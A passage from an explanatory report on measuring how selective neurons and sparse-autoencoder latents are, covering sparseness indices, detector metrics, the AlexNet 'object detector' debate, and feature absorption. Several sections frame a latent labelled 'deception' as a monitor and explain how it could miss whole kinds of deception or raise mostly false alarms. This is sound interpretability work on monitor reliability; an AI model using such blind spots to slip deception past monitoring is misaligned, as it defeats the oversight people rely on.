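$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ up to a cutoff rank $r_0$ and zero beyond it. Using up the budget puts the cutoff at a rank proportional to $N^{1/\beta}$. So a larger network isolates more features, and isolates the important ones more cleanly, but the number of isolated features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about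 1.4 and 2. One model family, DINOv3, did not follow the pattern. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this is because its training puts additional constraints on the intermediate layers.

The matching procedure favours selective neurons, because a neuron dominated by one common feature is easier to match than one with an unusual mixture. As expected, Rosetta neurons are more selective than others at any given size. The new finding is that the gap widens with scale.

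They also tested one neuron as a filter. They picked the Rosetta neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that responded most strongly to JavaScript in a general collection of text, then used it to select functions from a separate collection of code in six programming languages. Using separate collections avoids the bias of choosing and scoring a neuron on the same data. About 98% of the functions it selected were JavaScript. A non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer also had its strongest activations on JavaScript, but only about 9% of the functions it selected were JavaScript, barely more than the 6% from choosing at random. Two neurons can therefore get the same label from their top examples but differ greatly in how well they detect the concept.

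## Lifetime and population sparseness

Sparseness measures describe how unevenly a whole set of responses is spread. Unlike most selectivity indices, they do not single out a preferred concept. Lifetime sparseness is how unevenly one unit's responses are spread over many inputs (a row of the response table), and population sparseness is how unevenly the responses to one input are spread over many units (a column).

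### Computing lifetime sparseness

The usual starting point is a ratio that carries the names of the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. It divides the square of the mean response by the mean of the squared responses:

$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^2}.$$

If a unit responds equally to $k$ of $n$ inputs and not at all to the others, $a$ is $k/n$, the share of inputs that activate it. For graded responses, $na$ acts as an effective number of inputs. The scale is awkward because the least selective units score highest, so Vinje and Gallant turned it round in 2000 and stretched it to run from 0 to 1:

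$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-\frac{1}{n}}.$$

$S$ is 0 if all the responses are equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero. Some papers use the word "sparseness" for $a$ and others use it for $S$, so a sparseness of 0.77 can describe a broadly responding cell or a very selective one.

In the formula, $n$ is the number of stimuli for lifetime sparseness and the number of units for population sparseness. Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, recorded 46 units in the auditory cortex of mice while playing them 519 ultrasonic syllables. For lifetime sparseness, $r_i$ was one unit's mean response to syllable $i$, and $n$ was 519. For population sparseness, $r_i$ was unit $i$'s mean response to one syllable, and $n$ was 46. The median lifetime sparseness was 0.43, and the median population sparseness was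 0.63. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses the same formula to compute both measures for the units of an artificial network.

The columns can also be concepts, as they are for the invented units:

| | Responses | Effective number of concepts | Lifetime sparseness | Class index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
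| Unit 3 | 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.71 |
| Unit 4 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 4.1 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

For unit 3, the mean response is 2 and the mean squared response is 8, so $a$ is 4/8 and $S$ is 0.5/0.8. Lifetime sparseness ranks unit 2 above unit 3, but the class index ranks them the other way round. The class index includes unit 2's second response of 10 in "the rest", which counts against the unit. The sparseness formula treats that response as another large value, and a row with two large values and three zeros is quite uneven. Unit 3's four weak responses add up to 40% of its total. The class index averages them down to 1, but the sparseness formula counts all four.

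Like the class index, lifetime sparseness becomes very lenient in large tables. A unit that responds equally to ten unrelated concepts out of a thousand has an $S$ of 0.99. If unit 3 responded at 6 to one concept and at 1 to the other 999, its $S$ would be 0.02. Weak background activity therefore lowers $S$ much more than a handful of extra triggers does.

Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the background, but doing so can change the score substantially. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed macaques 23 faces and 45 other images and found an average $a$ of 0.65 in cells that mainly preferred faces. When they subtracted each cell's spontaneous firing rate, the average fell to 0.33. As with the contrast index, any negative responses produced by the subtraction can push the score above 1. For example, a row of 5, −1, −1, −1, −1 has an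 $S$ of 1.24.

Excess kurtosis, which Dravid and colleagues used for output weights, avoids the baseline problem because adding a constant to every response leaves it unchanged. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, use it as their main measure:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\right)^2} - 3.$$

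Each value in unit 3's row is half the corresponding value in unit 1's row, plus 1, so both units have the same kurtosis, 0.25. Unit 2 has a kurtosis of −1.83. The two standard measures of lifetime sparseness disagree about whether unit 2 or unit 3 is sparser. Kurtosis also cannot distinguish a unit with steady background activity from one without it.

Noise inflates $S$ even though computing it doesn't involve choosing the input with the largest response. If a cell's true response is 2 to every input, but measurement error gives the recorded means a standard deviation of 1, $a$ falls from 1 to about 0.8 and $S$ rises from 0 to about 0.2. A cell that fires a single spike in the whole experiment gets an $S$ of 1. Among the cells that Lehky and colleagues recorded, those with lower mean responses tended to be more selective, with a correlation of −0.52. Noise may not be the reason, but researchers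 should check for it before drawing strong conclusions from the scores of rarely active units.

### When the two kinds of sparseness part

It is tempting to assume that selective units make for sparse populations. Four units and four inputs are enough to show that they need not:

| | Lifetime sparseness | Population sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit responds only to its own input | 1 for every unit | 1 for every input |
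| All four units respond equally, and only to input A | 1 for every unit | 0 for A; undefined for the others |
| One unit responds equally to every input; the other three are silent | 0 for the active unit; undefined for the others | 1 for every input |

In the middle case, every unit is as selective as possible, yet input A activates the entire population. In the last case, only one unit is active, and it is the same one for every input, so it carries no information about the input. The undefined entries are 0/0.

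Lehky and colleagues credit Willmore and Tolhurst with pointing out, in 2001, that researchers should distinguish lifetime sparseness from population sparseness. Willmore and Tolhurst had computed both for several coding schemes modelled on biology. Their three measures of population sparseness agreed closely, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness. Filters resembling cells in the primary visual cortex had high lifetime kurtosis and rather low population sparseness, although many people had assumed they were sparse in both senses. Principal components, the directions along which images vary most, had the highest population sparseness. A likely explanation is that the first few have such large responses that they dominate the population's response to almost any image.

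A manipulation can also affect one kind of sparseness and not the other. When Reilly and colleagues replaced the natural syllables with synthetic reconstructions, median lifetime sparseness dropped slightly but significantly, from 0.43 to 0.40, while population sparseness did not change significantly.

### The dispute over inferior temporal cortex

For a long time, physiologists recorded only a few cells at once and sometimes used lifetime sparseness as a substitute for population sparseness. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey visual system that contributes to object recognition.

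Franco, Rolls and colleagues (2007), in *Neuronal selectivity, population sparseness, and ergodicity in the inferior temporal visual cortex*, showed macaques 20 images of faces and objects. They kept only the cells whose responses differed significantly between images. In a set of 29 cells, the average $a$ was 0.77 along the rows and 0.77 down the columns, and the two averages were also close in a larger set of 41. They call a code with this match "weakly ergodic", a term from physics for a system in which one component's average over time equals the average over all components at one time. According to Franco and colleagues, the match requires the cells to have uncorrelated preferences. Across the 406 pairs in the set of 29 cells, the mean correlation between response profiles was low, at 0.049.

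Lehky and colleagues used far more data, 674 cells and 806 photographs, and included every cell they could record stably, whether or not it was selective. Population sparseness was higher than lifetime sparseness on all four measures they tried. The medians were:

| | Lifetime | Population | Population, after dividing each cell's responses by its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
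| Excess kurtosis | 1.88 | 9.61 | 7.98 |
| Entropy-based index | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Index comparing mean and maximum | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last column deals with an artefact. Lehky and colleagues illustrate it with 99 cells that fire 10 spikes per second to every image and one that fires 100 to every image. The population sparseness is 0.41, although no cell distinguishes any image from any other. Dividing each cell's responses by that cell's mean makes all the responses equal and lowers the score to 0.

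Franco and colleagues also equalised the cells' mean rates, so the last column is the right comparison for their result. Their two averages on the scale of $S$ are both 0.24, fairly close to the 0.29 and 0.36 in the larger study. The normalisation removes most of the raw gap between 0.29 and 0.56. The gap stays large with kurtosis, because a few extreme values have much more influence on a fourth power.

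Lehky and colleagues attribute the earlier result to its small sample. When they computed kurtosis on random subsets of their own data, both kinds of sparseness rose with subset size, but population sparseness rose faster, so a small sample would hide much of the difference between them. This explanation is plausible, though the different rules for including cells could also have contributed.

They then looked for the cause of the high population sparseness. Removing the 10% of cells with the highest selectivity had little effect, but removing the 10% with the widest range of responses lowered it substantially. When they divided each cell's responses by their standard deviation, population sparseness fell below lifetime sparseness. Population sparseness was high mainly because some cells have a much wider response range than others, so a population can look sparse even if its cells aren't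 especially selective.

Their broader interpretation is that each cell responds to a fairly simple feature, and that there are very many different features. In *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, Dong, Liu and Hu (2017) tested whether such a code would produce the observed pattern. They simulated 10,000 cells and 2,000 images, with each cell responding to at most 100 or 200 randomly chosen images. Population sparseness exceeded lifetime sparseness in most cases, although the kurtosis values varied a lot. The simulation shows that the proposed code can produce this ordering, but other codes might produce it too. Lehky and colleagues reproduced it with a model that had no features, in which each cell drew its responses from its own random distribution.

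They also argue against grandmother cells in this area, because a cell's second-largest response was on average 89% of its largest. This is good evidence against cells that respond to a single photograph, but weaker evidence against cells that represent a category, since a "fish" cell should respond about equally to its two best pictures of fish.

### Selectivity in randomly connected networks

A unit can have high lifetime sparseness without learning or development having tuned it to anything. In *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014) show that random wiring can be enough. They simulated a network of randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory spiking neurons. Its input came from a layer of neurons that responded to each stimulus with a random pattern of firing rates.

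Neurons in such a network can be selective because of what physiologists call the balanced state, in which inhibition cancels nearly all of the average excitation and the synapses are strong enough for the remaining differences between stimuli to matter. The firing threshold then removes the weaker responses. Without this balance, a neuron would be expected to respond about equally to everything, because the sum of $K$ random inputs is proportional to $K$, while the differences between stimuli grow only as $\sqrt{K}$. With a thousand inputs, the differences are around 3% of the total. On an index that also runs from 0 to 1, the excitatory neurons had a mean selectivity of 0.68 and a population sparseness of 0.72, and the inhibitory neurons had 0.56 and 0.62.

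The input neurons were already selective, with a score of 0.75, so the random network preserved selectivity rather than creating it. It needed the balanced state to do so. A neuron's preferred stimuli in this model depend on its random connections, so they need not belong to one concept. Excitatory connections were slightly more common between neurons with similar preferences, which an experimenter could easily mistake for purposeful wiring.

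Artificial neurons have a simpler version of the problem. Take an untrained neuron with a rectifier, and suppose that its weighted input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the test inputs. Its mean response is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and its mean squared response is $\sigma^2/2$, so

$$a = \frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = \frac{1}{\pi}, \qquad S \approx 1-\frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.68.$$

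Lowering the neuron's bias by one standard deviation raises $S$ to 0.91, and lowering it by two raises $S$ to 0.99. The neuron's weights are still as random as before, but it responds less often. A lifetime sparseness of 0.9 is therefore not evidence of learned selectivity without a comparison to untrained units that are active equally often.

### How the recording method changes the score

The values in a response table depend on how the instrument converts neural activity into numbers. Calcium imaging, the main alternative to electrodes, uses a microscope to record light from a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a cell, which happens when the cell fires.

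Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared imaging with electrode recording in the visual cortex of awake mice, using the same stimuli and closely matched procedures. The data covered 41,578 imaged neurons and 11,030 recorded with electrodes, and both sets were restricted to neurons that were probably excitatory. Stimulus preferences matched across the two methods. But a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode data, and lifetime sparseness was consistently higher in the imaging data.

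Part of the reason is that the calcium signal exaggerates bursts. Four spikes in quick succession can produce a signal ten times as large as four isolated spikes. The software that extracts events from the light signal also tends to miss isolated spikes. Electrode recordings are biased the other way, because they over-represent very active neurons, miss quiet ones, and sometimes attribute one neuron's spikes to another. When Siegle and colleagues passed the electrode data through a model of how spikes become a calcium signal, the difference in selectivity shrank but did not disappear.

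This effect can be strong enough to reverse the ranking of two units with no change in the cells. If an instrument reported the square of each response, unit 3's row would become (36, 1, 1, 1, 1), and its lifetime sparseness would rise from 0.625 to 0.94. Unit 2 would stay at 0.75, because its two nonzero responses are equal.

This makes it hard to compare sparseness across studies. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that in awake macaques only about 0.5% of neurons responded to a given natural image at half their maximum or more, which is much sparser than earlier electrode recordings had suggested. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, by contrast, summarises earlier work as evidence that the visual cortex is "distributed rather than strongly sparse", with spike counts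 that roughly follow an exponential distribution, for which $S$ is only about 0.5. Differences between cell layers and between instruments may each explain some of the discrepancy. The dual-feature article also describes neurons whose low responses carry information as well as their high ones, which a measure of unevenness cannot detect.

Researchers who study artificial networks make similar choices in software. Counting small activations as zero or squaring activations raises a unit's lifetime sparseness. An autoencoder's learned constants and rectifier also set many weak responses to zero, which affects comparisons between its latents and neurons.

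### What autoencoder researchers report

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders seldom compute $S$. They usually report the average number of active latents per token, often written $L_0$. Many also report each latent's firing frequency (the share of tokens on which it is active) and the number of dead latents (those never active in a large sample of text).

These statistics treat a latent as either on or off. For on/off responses, $a$ is just the share of entries that are on. A latent's firing frequency is therefore its $a$ along the row, and the number of latents active on a token, divided by the total number of latents, is the $a$ down the column. Since counting the active entries by row or by column must give the same total,

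$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i = M\bar f,$$

where $M$ is the number of latents, $f_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$, and $\bar f$ is the average frequency. In the two 16,000-latent autoencoders that Fereidouni and colleagues compared, with 116 and 285 latents active at a time, the average latent was active on about 0.7% and 1.8% of tokens.

The equation links only the averages. An $L_0$ of 116 could mean that each of the 16,000 latents is active on 0.7% of tokens, or that 100 latents are active on every token and each of the others on 0.1%. Those 100 would have a lifetime sparseness near 0 if their activations were steady, but $L_0$ alone would not reveal them. $L_0$ also ignores activation strength, so it misses cases where a few latents account for a large share of the total activation.

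Dead latents inflate population sparseness. If 10 of 100 latents are equally active on a token, $S$ is 0.91. Adding 900 dead latents raises it to 0.99, though the autoencoder represents the token exactly as before. Researchers should therefore leave dead latents out of the count or report them separately. Physiologists have a harder problem because they can fail to detect silent cells, whereas a researcher with an autoencoder can list the silent units. Lehky and colleagues point out that their procedure would have missed any cell that had no spontaneous activity and responded to none of the images shown as the electrode advanced.

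For active latents, $S$ is too close to its maximum to be very informative. Firing frequencies of 0.7% and 1.8% give $S$ values of 0.993 and 0.982. A histogram of the frequencies on a logarithmic scale shows the differences better.

### Why sparse training does not give one concept per latent

Sparsity seems to help, since the sparser autoencoders scored higher in the comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues. But the training penalty depends on how active the latents are, and a latent for two concepts need not be more active than two separate latents combined. If cats and cars never appear in the same image, each image of a cat or a car activates one latent, whether the autoencoder has one latent for both or one for each. Separate latents have an advantage only in reconstruction error, and only if the autoencoder has a latent to spare.

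Suppose the autoencoder has only one latent left for cats and cars, which are equally common and have directions 72 degrees apart, like neighbours in the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues. If the latent points along the cat direction, it reconstructs cats perfectly but leaves a squared error of $\sin^2 72° \approx 0.90$ for cars, an average of 0.45. If it points midway between the two, the error is $\sin^2 36° \approx 0.35$ for both. The mixed latent therefore gives the better reconstruction with the same number of active latents. A penalty on total activation favours the cat latent, whose average activation is 0.65 against 0.81, so a heavy enough penalty could change the outcome, but with a light one training would produce the mixed latent.

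The models that Bricken and colleagues limited to one active neuron at a time are an even clearer case, because their neurons were polysemantic at maximum population sparseness. A strong preference for sparsity can also produce latents for combinations of concepts, as with the coloured shapes. Training for sparsity also doesn't guarantee that activity becomes steadily sparser, as the title of *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* indicates.

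A latent that fires rarely can still respond to many concepts. If a concept appears on one token in 100,000, a latent that is active on 0.7% of tokens could respond to 700 such concepts. A latent that detects nouns perfectly would be active on a large share of ordinary text and would look suspiciously dense. How often a latent should be active depends on how common its concept is. If a latent labelled "deception" is active on one token in 10,000, that frequency does not measure how many of those tokens involve deception.

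## Hits, misses and false alarms: the unit as a detector

Someone who monitors a unit labelled "deception" is using it as a detector. They choose a threshold, treat every response above it as an alarm, and need to know how many cases of deception they will catch and how many alarms will be false. The measures in this section can be used to estimate both, unlike selectivity indices and sparseness measures, but they require test inputs labelled for whether they contain the concept.

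### Four counts and the measures built from them

For a given concept and threshold, every test input is a hit (concept present, response above the threshold), a miss (present, below), a false alarm (absent, above) or a correct rejection (absent, below). The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}},$$

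$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct rejections}}.$$

Recall is also called sensitivity or hit rate. Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, or equivalently recall plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that crosses its threshold at the same rate whether or not the concept is present. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

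Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually produces more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it (AUROC) is the probability that a random input with the concept produces a larger response than a random input without it, counting ties as half. Chance performance gives an AUROC of 0.5. The 85% that corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.46 is an AUROC of 0.85.

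The invented units look rather different as detectors of their first concept. The table is based on five equally common concepts. Each concept always produces the same response in a given unit, except in the second version of unit 3. There, one in ten images from the other concepts produces a response of 10, stronger than the 6 from the first concept, and the remaining images from those concepts produce none. The threshold is 9 for unit 4 and 5 for the other units.

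| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Informedness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Unit 3, steady background | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3, second trigger | 0.71 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 4 detects its first concept perfectly, although its class index is only 0.33. It detects its second concept poorly, because any threshold low enough to include a response of 8 also includes the responses of 10 to the first concept. Only the second of the two versions of unit 3 raises false alarms.

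With a thousand concepts in the table instead of five, Unit 2's false-positive rate falls to 1/999 and its informedness rises to 0.999, much as its class index does. But its precision stays at 0.50, because cars still cause half of its alarms.

### Rare concepts

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that contain the concept. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

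$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose a concept is present in 1 of 1,000 inputs, and a unit detects it with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the unit detects 90 of them. It also responds to 1% of the other 99,900, giving 999 false alarms. Its informedness is 0.89, but its precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. At the same recall, precision would reach 50% only if the false-positive rate fell to 0.0009.

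On a test set in which half the inputs contain the concept, the same unit at the same threshold would have a precision of 99%. Precision measured on balanced data is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on ordinary text. F1 also depends on the base rate. A detector that raises an alarm on every input has an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data and 0.002 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Informedness and AUROC do not change with the base rate, which makes them useful for comparing units, but a unit can score well on both and still produce far more false alarms than hits when the concept is rare.

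One alternative is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which chance is the base rate rather than 0.5. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports this area for image concepts because each test compares one category with all the others, of which there can be 999. Whichever summary researchers use, they should also report recall and the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold so that readers can calculate precision for their own base rate.

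### Measuring five thousand AlexNet units

How much the choice of measure matters in practice is clearest from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers, known as conv5, fc6 and fc7. For each unit they computed:

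- precision among the 60 images with the largest responses, for whichever class supplied the most of them;
- the class index;
- recall at perfect precision, meaning the share of a class's images that produce a larger response than any image from another class, and a looser version that allows 5% of the alarms to be false;
- the highest informedness for any class and threshold, along with the recall and specificity at that point;
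- whether the unit was "localist", meaning that every image of one class produced a larger response than every other image.

No unit was localist. The standard is strict, but earlier work had found units that met it in small recurrent networks that had learned to hold several words in memory at once. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a class index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Across all three layers, the highest recall any unit reached at perfect precision was 0.08.

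Some units scored near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another. In this comparison, precision refers to the top 100 images:

| Unit | Class index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Gale and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to images that produce no response. When a unit doesn't respond to most images, its mean over "all other classes" is close to zero, so almost any class with a few responses gets a high index. A unit that responds to only one image in the collection has a class index of 1. The index also fails to single out one class. In fc7, it averaged 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan, at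 14%.

Across all units, the correlation between precision and the class index was 0.38, and neither measure had a correlation above 0.15 with maximum informedness. Readers of a paper that reports only one of these measures therefore learn very little about the other two.

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise what a unit responds to from computer-generated images that activate it strongly. For 59% of the units in AlexNet's output layer, where each unit stands for a class by design, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object, animal or place. The same was true of 4.3% of units in conv5 and 3.1% in fc6. For those fc6 units, the object people named matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only 23% of the time.

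### The Monarch butterfly unit

With a threshold that includes only the 60 images that activate it most, unit fc6.1199 detects Monarch butterflies with high precision but low recall. Of those 60 images, 59 show a Monarch, a precision of 0.98. The collection contains 1,241 Monarch images, so the recall is 0.05. Monarch images occur across the unit's whole range of responses, and 72 of them produce no response.

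Lowering the threshold until informedness peaks at 0.82 catches most of the butterflies. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above this threshold are not butterflies, and call this the false-alarm rate. In this report's terms, it is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate, which cannot be higher than 0.18 when informedness is 0.82. Their false-alarm rate of 0.02 at the stricter threshold confirms this reading, because it matches 1 wrong image out of 60, while the false-positive rate there is about 1 in 720,000.

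The unit is silent for 596,734 images, or 83% of the collection, whereas a false-positive rate of 99% would mean that it responded to practically everything. False alarms far outnumber hits because only 1 image in 580 shows a Monarch butterfly. Since 72 butterflies produce no response, recall at any threshold above zero is at most 0.94, and the false-positive rate at the best threshold is then at most 0.12. At that rate, the 720,295 other images would produce about 88,000 false alarms, against fewer than 1,200 hits. Non-butterflies would therefore make up at most 98.7% of the images above the threshold, slightly below the reported figure. With equal numbers of butterflies and other images, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 89%.

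The unit carries a good deal of information about butterflies, and a later layer could combine it with other units to recognise them. But it fails as a detector on its own, because it misses 95% of the butterflies at a strict threshold and nearly all of its alarms are false at a lenient one.

### What does an "object detector" detect?

Gale and colleagues were responding to a well-known claim in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). Zhou and colleagues trained a network with AlexNet's architecture on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled only with one of 205 types of scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". For each unit, they showed crowdworkers the 60 images that activated it most, with the responsible region picked out. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit it. About 60% of the units in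 each layer had a precision (the share of images that fit the theme) above 75%, the cut-off Zhou and colleagues used in their analysis.

In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units responded to objects, although no training label had named an object. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognising a type of scene, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of photographs until the network was about to misclassify them. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs. These results make it plausible that the network detects objects because they help it to classify scenes.

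The top-60 test is the weak point because it cannot reveal misses, and a worker who names the theme after seeing the images can choose whatever label fits them best. Zhou and colleagues also drew precision-recall curves for the object units on a separate set of 8,220 fully annotated scenes, but Gale and colleagues took up and criticised only the 75% cut-off.

Gale and colleagues also examined units that a later method, Network Dissection, had labelled as bus detectors in two newer networks. Network Dissection measures the overlap between the image area where a unit is active and the area that people have marked as showing the concept, then divides it by the total area the two cover. A unit counts as a detector if the result is above 0.04. On 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses, none of these units reached a precision of 0.6 among its 100 strongest images. In one of the networks, GoogLeNet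 trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest overlap score had a precision of 0.00. This is good evidence that a threshold of 0.04 is too low. Still, the best unit had a precision of 0.58, almost 200 times the 0.3% expected by chance.

A defender of object detectors can reply that these tests use the wrong concept. Gale and colleagues scored every AlexNet unit against ImageNet's thousand classes, but a unit may respond to something other than one of those classes. Unit fc6.1199, for example, might respond to an orange and black pattern. Another insect with that pattern would then be a hit, and a Monarch with closed wings in poor light may be a correct rejection. Similarly, each of the six lamp units responds to a particular type of lamp. If the six types were equally common and each unit detected its own type perfectly, each unit would have a recall of only 1/6 for "lamp".

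Gale and colleagues accept much of this. They write that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with an object category, and that what counts as an "object detector" is a question of terminology. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a unit should have some threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms, so that recall and precision are both above 0.5. They do not think 8% recall at perfect precision is enough.

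The reply that a unit detects some feature also cannot be tested until someone specifies the feature and labels new images for it. And a unit that detects something else very well is of little use to someone who wants to monitor a model for deception.

### Misses that the examples do not show

Many autoencoder latents are exactly zero on most inputs, so researchers usually count any activation above zero as an alarm. They also tend to label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. This is a rough check of precision at high activations but gives no information about recall, because it leaves out texts that don't activate the latent.

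In a 2024 update to the Transformer Circuits Thread, its series of interpretability articles, Anthropic examined the recall of latents it had earlier presented as examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. A newer Claude model rated how relevant 160,000 text snippets were to each of several concepts. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions were mostly inactive on snippets rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for their concepts. The brain-science latent, for example, did not respond to a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue. Other latents responded to more of these snippets. One that responds to histories of tourist attractions was active on every snippet rated highly for tourist attractions, but the latent that responded most to the brain-science snippets seemed to be about experiments with human subjects.

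Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall without relying on a label. They gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent, asked it to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent. In an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Badly written texts don't fully explain these misses. When human raters compared the new texts with the original examples, they judged 79% of those that failed to activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of those that activated it.

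By this test, 94% of the interpretable latents had a recall above one half. This result is not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which looks much worse, because the two tests used different texts. Tian and colleagues' texts imitated the latent's own strongest examples, whereas the Anthropic researchers searched ordinary text for everything that fits the label. A latent can respond reliably to a narrow kind of brain-science text and still miss most brain science. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude rare latents and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the latents in autoencoders of this size. Among the remaining latents, average recall was lower in larger autoencoders for all seven designs they compared.

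### Feature absorption

Some misses have a known cause. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that respond to a word's first letter, a label anyone can check. They found a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that was active on words starting with S (F1 of 0.81). It responded to nearly every S-word in their example prompt but was silent on "short". Another latent, which responds to various spellings of "short", was active instead.

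They call this feature absorption because the specific latent absorbs the general feature. It follows from the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S. Suppose the model represents the two properties as directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each property uses both for the word "short", with a total activation of 2. If the "short" latent instead points midway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activations alone, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, as long as the "starts with S" latent does not activate on this word.

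Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. One was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a four-latent autoencoder recovered all of them. They then changed one of the rarer features so that it occurred only together with the common one. The latent for the common feature stopped firing when the rarer feature was present. Its precision was still perfect, but its recall fell to 0.20/0.25, or 0.8.

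In the language model, they checked that the "short" latent supplies the information about the first letter. They compared it with a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the first letter from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The latent's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's direction as the main S latent's was, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much. Setting it to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. This effect disappeared once they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's.

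The absorption rate is the fraction of words classified correctly by the probe that show absorption. A word counts if all of the main latents for the letter are inactive and a single other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where the effect is spread over several latents or where the main latent is only weakened. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, extends the measure to some of these cases and to the model's later layers.

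Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. Sparsity also affected the balance between misses and false alarms. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparsest autoencoders, and low precision and high recall in those with many active latents. The latents did not match the probe at any setting.

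Absorption is more troublesome than ordinary splitting. In ordinary splitting, one latent might respond to words starting with a capital L and another to words starting with a small l, and anyone who finds both can use them together without losing anything. In absorption, a latent fails to respond to some unexpected cases of its feature, and its examples don't show that these cases are missing. If a model's "deception" latent worked like its "starts with S" latent, it might not respond to some common kind of deception, such as invoice fraud, because another latent is devoted to invoice fraud.

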